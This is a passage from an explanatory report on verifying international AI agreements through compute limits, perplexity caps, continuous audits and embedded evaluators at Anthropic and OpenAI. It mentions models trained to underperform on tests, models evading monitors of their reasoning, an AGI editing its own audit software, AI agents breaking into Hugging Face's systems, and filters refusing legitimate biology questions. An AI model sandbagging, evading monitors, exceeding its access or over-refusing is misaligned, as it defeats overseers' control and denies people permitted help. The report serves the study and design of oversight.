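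Military sites are even harder to inspect. A government could declare a classified data centre but refuse entry, or leave it off the register. If an agreement exempted such sites, the largest secret training runs could easily be hidden there. Limiting the sites' outside connections might be a compromise, because inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to the code. An air force could then use an existing model behind a slow connection without revealing its queries, though it would still have to let foreign inspectors into the building.

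Some monitoring devices could also switch chips off, and a government might reasonably refuse equipment that a rival could use to disable its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt most universities and small companies.

Governments could test these tools together before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could try to fool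 each other's sensors in a data centre that held no secrets, although each would learn something about how to fool those sensors elsewhere.

### How small a cluster is safe to ignore?

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft exempts from monitoring can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but training seldom keeps a chip fully busy. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 times larger and takes about five years.

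The same calculation gives the times for larger groups of chips.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,600 | 4 hours | 18 days | 5 years |
| 8,000 | 52 minutes | 3.6 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A single exempt cluster could not quickly exceed the ban's limit, but in less than three weeks it could pass 10²² operations, the point at which the developer needs permission, outside any monitored building. Even one H100 would reach that threshold in about 289 days. To enforce the lower threshold physically, inspectors would have to register almost every machine with a few advanced chips. Otherwise, compliance in small clusters would depend on honest reporting, informers and national law.

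Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for much larger runs. Near the bottom of the range they consider, 2,000 chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 600 times the lower threshold.

A developer could also combine small clusters. One hundred of them would contain 1,600 chips, cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but even at a quarter of that speed they would need only 72 days. Inspections of large buildings would not detect this, but sales records might, because someone would have bought 100 clusters that were each just small enough to escape monitoring. An agreement could reduce the risk by applying the exemption to each owner instead of each room, and by requiring sellers to report repeat purchases.

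The right-hand column became more important in December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Anthropic disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been much higher. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. Even so, Corvane's 8,000 missing chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a year. Finishing in three months would take about 30,000 chips, and a building that holds that many is still hard to hide.

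### What should a limit measure?

The main advantage of basing rules on compute is that inspectors can estimate it from outside a model and before training has finished. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve.

A limit on tested capability would be closer to what governments worry about. It could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score. However, nobody can test a finished model until training ends, and by then a thief could steal it. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests.

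In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a third yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models, and base shared safety standards on, how well they predict text. Before reinforcement learning, a model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

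*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. With three tokens and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

According to figures OpenAI released, the loss, also called log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers could agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

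A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because it accounts for gains from better methods, such as one that lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the chips. Perplexity may also be directly connected to safety. Companies monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write out, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning.

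Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. The OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

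According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by adjusting their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap on the first stage of training would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

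OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate, based on reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies that could improve only through reinforcement learning would probably invest more in it.

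Halving the speed would still be very useful to a government that wanted time to prepare. But inspectors could not determine perplexity from power use, so someone would have to run the unfinished model on an agreed text that the developer had not used in training. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so their published figures are not comparable. Measuring loss per character would correct for this difference, but it would not prevent deliberate underperformance.

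An agreement could use compute to decide which projects to inspect closely, then use loss and capability tests to decide which may continue. Compute's crudeness as a measure would matter less under this approach, because a run that crossed the threshold would trigger an inspection without automatically breaking the rules. The threshold would need to be lower than for a ban, so that inspectors arrived early enough.

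Kaplan would track loss, the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute between uses. Inspectors could compare that breakdown with their own records of chip-hours, but they would have to test the model to find out whether it can evade its monitors.

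## How would a continuous audit of an AI system work?

A test result applies only to the version the auditors tested. If a developer updates its model every month and auditors examine it once a year, the audited version may be in use for one month in twelve. A harmful change made at a random time would go undiscovered for six months on average. With weekly tests, the average delay would fall to three and a half days.

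Some models change every couple of months. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the Chinese company DeepSeek put out ten releases under one model name, deepseek-chat, over nineteen months. A yearly audit would have covered about one release in six. Developers can also change a system's behaviour without changing the weights, for example by replacing a safety filter. Most of the nine companies in the study publish detailed safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model customers use is the one it tested. Such confirmation is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that nobody has changed it.

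In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how an audit goes out of date. Language models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and Facchini repeated the test over 13 months. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its bias towards graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The replacement models also had this bias, to different degrees.

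The original audit therefore still gave the correct direction of the bias but the wrong size. That error would be serious under an agreement with numerical limits, because the size would determine whether a model passes. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, while the model providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases that Facchini could check, the providers gave less notice than promised.

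### Following one rule through the cycle

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) defines continuous auditing as an ongoing process of collecting, analysing and reporting audit information, typically in real time or close to it. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published this auditing method as TS 104 008 in January 2026 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, although the Act does not require it. The method can apply to any AI system, and ETSI's examples are a customer-support assistant and a program that forecasts sales.

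Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer, has to show that its model refuses to help novices make a dangerous pathogen. Corvane first lists every rule that applies to the model, from laws to company policies. It then turns each rule into something a computer can measure, a step that ETSI calls operationalisation. For the pathogen rule, Corvane and its auditors write 2,000 requests for dangerous help. The indicator is the share of answers that would really help a novice, and the limit is 0.5%. They agree to run the test every week and whenever Corvane deploys a new version.

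A program sends the requests by the same route that customers use and saves every answer with the model's exact version. It also checks a sample of real conversations. In the first week it finds four harmful answers to the 2,000 requests, or 0.2%. This is within the limit, so the program reports that the model conforms. The auditors can check the saved answers.

Four months later, Corvane connects the model to its new research tool, and the change triggers another test. The model gives 26 harmful answers, or 1.3%, and loses its conforming status. Corvane disconnects the tool, and the model regains its status after giving only three harmful answers in the next test. The auditors have a dated record of the failure and the repair.

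ETSI's two examples each compare a measurement with a limit. The support assistant passes because 0.3% of its outputs and logs contain personal data, below the limit of 0.5%. The sales forecaster fails because customers' behaviour has drifted too far from its training data, scoring 0.27 on a drift index with a limit of 0.20. ETSI's sample report calls the forecaster "non-conformant (temporary)" and gives the company eight days to retrain it. In that time, bad sales forecasts might leave a shop with too much stock, but help with pathogens could be catastrophic. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify which failures require a developer to disconnect something immediately.

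### How much does a pass prove?

A small test can't prove that harmful answers are rare. If Corvane's model gave no harmful answers to 200 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditors would need about 600 requests without a failure to be that confident of a rate below 0.5%. ETSI requires organisations to identify such uncertainty in their measurements.

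The average failure rate can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if each attempt is independent. For catastrophic tasks, the time and skill an attacker needs to succeed would be a more useful indicator. Auditors would also have to check that the model still answers ordinary biology questions, because a model that refused everything would pass the pathogen test.

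Grading the answers is harder than in ETSI's examples. A program can find telephone numbers in a log, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen takes expertise. Few experts would read 2,000 such answers every week, so another AI model would probably sort them first and experts would check a sample. Under ETSI's rules, the uncertainty estimate must also cover the grading model's mistakes.

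Developers may also learn to pass the test without making the model safer. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a company could tune its system to a known set of questions while the system's behaviour changed outside them. They suggest rotating the questions and keeping some secret, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Under ETSI's method, the company leads the choice of indicators and limits, even when an outside body judges the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, with auditors free to define their own measures. An international agreement would have to set the limits itself, or Corvane could pass at 0.5% while a foreign competitor passed at 5%.

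The company may assess itself, show the results to an independent auditor or use them to obtain a certificate. ETSI describes a "living certificate", where the certifying body's computers read new evidence as it arrives and can automatically trigger renewal or revocation. The company remains responsible for the integrity of that evidence. The certificate can therefore reflect failures quickly if the company is honest, but a company could keep its certificate by sending false data.

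### When to test again

A continuous audit can include tests that run only some of the time. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, combines continuous monitoring with reviews on fixed dates, scheduled challenges to the safeguards, and reassessment after particular events. In a challenge, auditors might plant a harmful answer in Corvane's records to see whether the monitoring program finds it.

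Brundage and colleagues would audit things more often the faster they change. Auditors might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and investigate training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated tools would monitor settings and behaviour that can change daily. ICAO already works partly like this, collecting information from states continuously but visiting only a few each year. Each AI certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If those conditions changed materially, the company would automatically lose the certificate or drop to a lower grade.

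Nobody has settled what counts as a material change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers, each with a different consequence. A developer that changed a component, such as a filter or a tool, would have to disclose the change. If the system's answers drifted measurably, the developer would update its documentation. A large change in capability, or in what the system refuses to do, would require a full new evaluation.

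In Corvane's case, connecting the research tool would at first require only disclosure. The rise in harmful answers would require a full evaluation only after someone had measured it. An agreement could close that gap by requiring a short test of dangerous capabilities whenever a developer changes a component that affects what the system can do.

Companies that build products on someone else's model may not know when the model changes. ETSI would let these companies' audit software query the supplier's current status. A hospital that used Corvane's model could then learn of the failed test the same day and switch to another model. Facchini also recommends that every response be labeled with the model version that produced it, which would help the hospital find any advice it had received from the faulty version.

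### Auditing the whole company

Even a perfect score on the pathogen test would not show that Corvane was safe. The company might have a less restricted version that only its staff use. A thief might copy the weights and run them without the filters that blocked the harmful answers. Or a manager might release the model even if it failed the test.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The proposal focuses on models within about a year of the best available whose developers keep the weights private. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can alter their own copies, and an audit of the developer would not detect those changes.

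*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside companies to assess the AI those companies use internally. The evaluators would check whether monitoring software covers the important actions of AI agents and recognises harmful ones, and whether employees respond to its warnings. They would also look for ways agents could get around restrictions, and test models for deception throughout their development. The work would be continuous, with public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

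An audit limited to how customers use an AI system would miss harm done during development. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In The Millennium Project's 2023 collection, Francesca Rossi of IBM argued that auditors should concentrate on how people use AI systems, because restricting research could hold back work on making AI safe. But auditors can examine internal tests without forbidding research, so her concern is a better argument against broad bans than against audits of development.

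A company can protect its public service well and still leave the computers behind it exposed. To assess information security, auditors would therefore look at who can access the weights, the training systems and the company's internal code. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies.

To judge how a company makes decisions, auditors would compare its written policies with release checklists, records of past decisions and interviews with staff. At Corvane, they would ask who can overrule a failed test, whether anyone has done so, and what reasons that person gave. A computer could flag a release that followed a failed test, but people would have to find out why the release went ahead.

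### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test by a small team and a permanent inspection by several teams can both be called audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors could conclude | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | They found no glaring problems in that system | Yes |
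| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to important systems; samples of logs and computing records; safety documents; staff across the company | Company practice matches its policies in the areas they sampled | Close; the forecast was early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | The company has no large undisclosed training runs or major safety gaps, unless the deception is very sophisticated | No; perhaps early 2027 |
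| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; surprise visits | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to deceive them | No; perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-1 auditors would probably learn nothing about Corvane's hidden third data centre, because they would test the model that Corvane offered and largely accept what Corvane said about everything else. AAL-2 auditors would interview staff and read some of the computing records. They might notice a careless omission, but Corvane could still hide the site by keeping it out of the records they sampled.

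At AAL-3, auditors would try to account for all the company's computing power and should notice 8,000 missing chips if nobody had tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that tampering was possible, so they would examine the hardware, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to employees who revealed unrecorded computing. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or a flaw planted in the chips before delivery.

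Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Progress towards AAL-2 has been uneven. According to Charnock and colleagues, one evaluator from the non-profit METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Evaluators then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July hacking incident. Both visits examined the companies more deeply than ordinary product tests do, but were much shorter and narrower than an AAL-2 audit. Both companies have since promised evaluators more access.

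The levels available now pose a problem for a treaty because they assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. Audits at these levels could catch negligence, which would be valuable, but the United States and China would each worry mainly about deliberate cheating by the other. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may be necessary to verify cooperation between the two countries. Their forecast of late 2027 for AAL-4 was uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon. It looks optimistic, since tamper-resistant hardware strong enough to withstand a government still needs research.

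### Audit software in every system

The Millennium Project proposed a more radical continuous audit. Developers would build audit software into every AGI and connect it in real time to a national regulator, which would be connected to a UN agency. If the AGI did something unexpected, built-in software would pause it and start an evaluation. The UN might also put its own software in every certified AGI and update it continually, as antivirus companies do.

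Users would keep a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, detailed enough to recreate a decision and the factors behind it. For an AI system, the log would include the request, the answer, the model's version, its standing instructions and the results from any tools it used. A service that handled a billion requests a day, at 5 kilobytes each, would produce 5 terabytes of data a day, which fits on one large hard drive, so storage would not be a serious obstacle. Keeping the logs long enough might matter more. ETSI's support assistant stores its evidence for 180 days, but an investigator tracing a plot that took a year to prepare might need older records.

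Several contributors to the project's 2023 collection thought continuous auditing was workable. Ben Goertzel said it was a technical problem but not an incredibly hard one, although his company, TrueAGI, was developing such audits and had an interest in that view. Irakli Beridze, who worked on AI at a UN crime research institute, wanted a new international organisation to certify the audit system, the auditing firms and their software. Without certification, a country might reasonably suspect that a foreign audit program was a spying tool.

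The larger group that answered the 2023 survey was less enthusiastic. In that group, 38% of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to an independent body that would continually monitor compliance, compared with 29% for built-in auditing and 70% for an off switch. The switch could be automatic or controlled by a person, but either kind could respond only to violations that had been detected. Respondents who wanted the switch without the built-in software may have expected outside monitors to detect violations, or may not have considered who would.

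Some respondents worried about attacks. One warned that a hacker or a mistake could trigger the off switch and cause damage, and suggested switching off parts of an AGI instead of the whole system. Shared audit software would carry a similar risk, because hackers who took control of the UN's updates could reach every certified AGI at once. Several unrelated audit programs would limit the damage, but the agency would have to certify and maintain them all.

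Another objection was surveillance. A respondent thought real-time monitoring might be possible in totalitarian countries but would be very difficult in democracies. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and political views, and a government with live access to the logs could read all of it. A less intrusive design would leave the logs with the company and send the regulator only test results. Investigators could ask a court for particular records after an incident. This would protect users' privacy better, but the regulator would be slower to notice harm that the tests did not cover.

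The software might also fail to control the AGI it is meant to check. An AGI that can edit its own code could edit the audit program too, if it had access. The Millennium Project would address this by designing AGI so that it can't operate its own power switch without an agreed procedure. *R-BED* recommends enforcing limits on an AI system's authority outside the model. For an audit program, that would mean running it on separate computers that the AGI had no permission to change. The weaknesses that METR found at Anthropic suggest that outside monitors need regular testing too.

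One respondent argued that built-in governance software should be voluntary because it would do little or nothing to stop people who ignore laws and treaties. The audit program would be separate software running alongside the model's weights, so anyone who stole the weights could leave it out. Inspectors could require every server in a registered data centre to run the program before loading a model, but they could not enforce this on a stolen copy running on 16 chips in the back room of an office.

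## Who would do the auditing, by whose standards, and what could they miss?

Software can collect audit evidence, but people have to choose the tests and judge the results. For Corvane, the imaginary developer, those people could be its own staff, a private firm it pays, a non-profit group, the government's AI safety institute or, if states created one, an international inspectorate.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
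|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Widest | Know their own models best | Weakest, since managers can overrule or dismiss them | Low, and the company pays |
| Private firm | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on security and management, newer to testing models | Limited if the developer chooses and pays it | From about $300,000 for a short audit to several million dollars a year |
| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | High, but in small teams | Better if it refuses payment, though the developer can still end its access | Mostly donors' money, which limits its size |
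| National institute | A law can guarantee it | Varies widely between countries | Strong towards companies, weaker towards its own government | Taxes or industry fees |
| International inspectorate | Whatever the treaty grants | It would have to recruit or borrow experts | Strongest, if no single state controls it | Probably the highest |

The inspectorate's cost would depend mainly on salaries. If it hired 200 specialists at $500,000 each, the low end of what senior engineers may earn in frontier AI, it would spend $100 million a year on salaries, the price of only about 3,200 H100 chips in 2025. States could easily afford this, but they would have to accept an international agency paying its staff several times what nuclear inspectors earn.

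### Matching the auditor to the audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine high-risk fields, nearly all in the United States. The cases include certifying aircraft, approving medical software, checking companies' annual accounts and protecting nuclear power plants from hackers. For each case, the paper looks separately at who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

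From these cases they derived a three-step method. The first step is to ask how critical an audit is. It is more critical if the auditor will see sensitive information, if the company's claims are expensive to check, if the risks are uncertain, and if a failure could harm outsiders. A highly critical audit needs a public body, or an auditor that a public body appoints. The second step is to ask who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. This matters more when an audit is less critical. The last step is to assign the design, the collection and the judgement to suitable auditors.

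Aviation regulators are heavily involved in all three tasks. In radio equipment security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Corvane's pathogen test is critical on every count. The questions themselves are dangerous, grading the answers takes experts, nobody knows the size of the risk, and the victims could be anywhere. A national institute should therefore run it. Checking whether managers signed the release forms is much less critical, so a private firm could do that while the institute reviewed a sample of the firm's work.

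Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for advanced AI in general. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Under public supervision, private firms could audit security and management and run tests that need only the model's answers. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this.

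The study shows who does the audits, but not how well they work. It assumes they work when the auditor suits the conditions, yet heavy involvement by public bodies did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. The study considers only civilian audits within one jurisdiction, where a public body's main advantage is its independence from the company. But the Chinese government would not regard an American institute as independent in a dispute with the United States.

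Who pays a private auditor can matter as much as who employs it. Stein and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI agreement could copy this by charging every developer a fee and letting a public body choose the auditors.

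### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No public body chose the evaluators who moved into the offices of leading developers in late 2026. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), developers pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

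Anthropic began with six people from METR, who work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not, and it removed nothing. The reviewers in that case worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

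OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, listing four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Much of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

| Evaluator and host | Arrangement | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
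| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo needs its confirmation or separate proof to publish what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that only staff use |
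| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, one still provisional | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of researchers | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal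 Slack messages. Only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An auditor has a conflict of interest when its client might buy it, even if it turns the offer down, as Goodfire reportedly did.

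### When the evaluators find something

METR's first reports under the new access show how much an evaluator can tell the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check most of its reasoning.

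On the same day, METR published a criticism that Anthropic could not block. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the danger that AI begins to automate AI research.

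METR also could not make Anthropic act on its findings. After a review earlier in the year, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend its public risk report, which would not change any model. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a group within the board of the OpenAI Foundation that will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a model's release. The evaluators themselves can only give warnings and publish their findings with redactions.

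*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but if a company replaces its model every two months, a three-month delay means the public reads about a model that has already been replaced. An agreement could set a short deadline for publication and require that the full findings go to a regulator immediately.

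The harshest critic of these arrangements is Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. METR's November criticism, published after Gyges wrote, is some evidence that these ties don't prevent it from disagreeing with Anthropic. The objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks don't have the power to remove their supervisors.

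Evaluators also become targets for theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR has worked inside two rival companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also drew on access to the best internal models at Google and Meta. This lets it compare developers, but anyone who broke into METR might learn about all four companies. An international inspectorate would hold even more secrets, and governments would be among those trying to steal them.

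### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

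The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their joint letter, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

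OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to punish real leaks. But even if OpenAI was right in all three cases, another employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to share may tell an evaluator nothing. A treaty could reduce that risk by listing what staff may always tell an auditor and requiring an outside body to review any dismissal connected with an audit.

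### Whose values?

Auditors also need a standard, and states disagree about much of what an AI system should do. When the Millennium Project asked its contributors in 2023 how continuous audits would address values, one wanted AGI systems to develop their own values, which would leave auditors with nothing to test against. Certifying the auditors, as Irakli Beridze proposed, could show that they were competent, but someone would still have to define what counts as a failure. Francesca Rossi's advice to concentrate on how people use AI is more helpful. National laws already govern schools, courts and newspapers, so states could leave many uses to those laws and agree only on dangers that cross borders.

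| Subject | Who could set the standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | All parties together | Nearly every state has renounced these weapons by treaty |
| Theft of model weights | All parties together | A stolen model can cause harm anywhere |
| Resisting human control | All parties together, once better tests exist | No government wants to lose control of its own systems |
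| Help with cyberattacks | Partly shared | States fear attacks but also carry them out |
| Discrimination | Shared methods, national limits | Laws protect different groups |
| Political speech and religion | Each state | Governments want opposite results |

Standards for political content would be the hardest to agree on. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A model could therefore fail a Chinese audit for criticising the Chinese Communist Party and a US audit for refusing to. In 2023, OpenAI's founders avoided the problem by leaving individual countries to decide what an AI may say, and an audit treaty would probably have to do the same. It could still require developers to publish their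 rules on political topics, and auditors could check that a model follows those rules without judging them.

Even the weapons test requires value judgments. Suppose a stricter filter cuts Corvane's harmful answers from 0.5% to 0.1%, but makes it refuse 8% of legitimate biology questions instead of 1%. If scientists ask a million of these questions a month, the stricter filter blocks 70,000 more. A country with a large vaccine industry might prefer the looser filter, but its neighbours would share the risk without the benefit. The parties would therefore have to agree on limits for both rates. They would also have to define "weapon" narrowly, or a government could use the shared test to suppress political writing it calls dangerous.

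### What audits can miss

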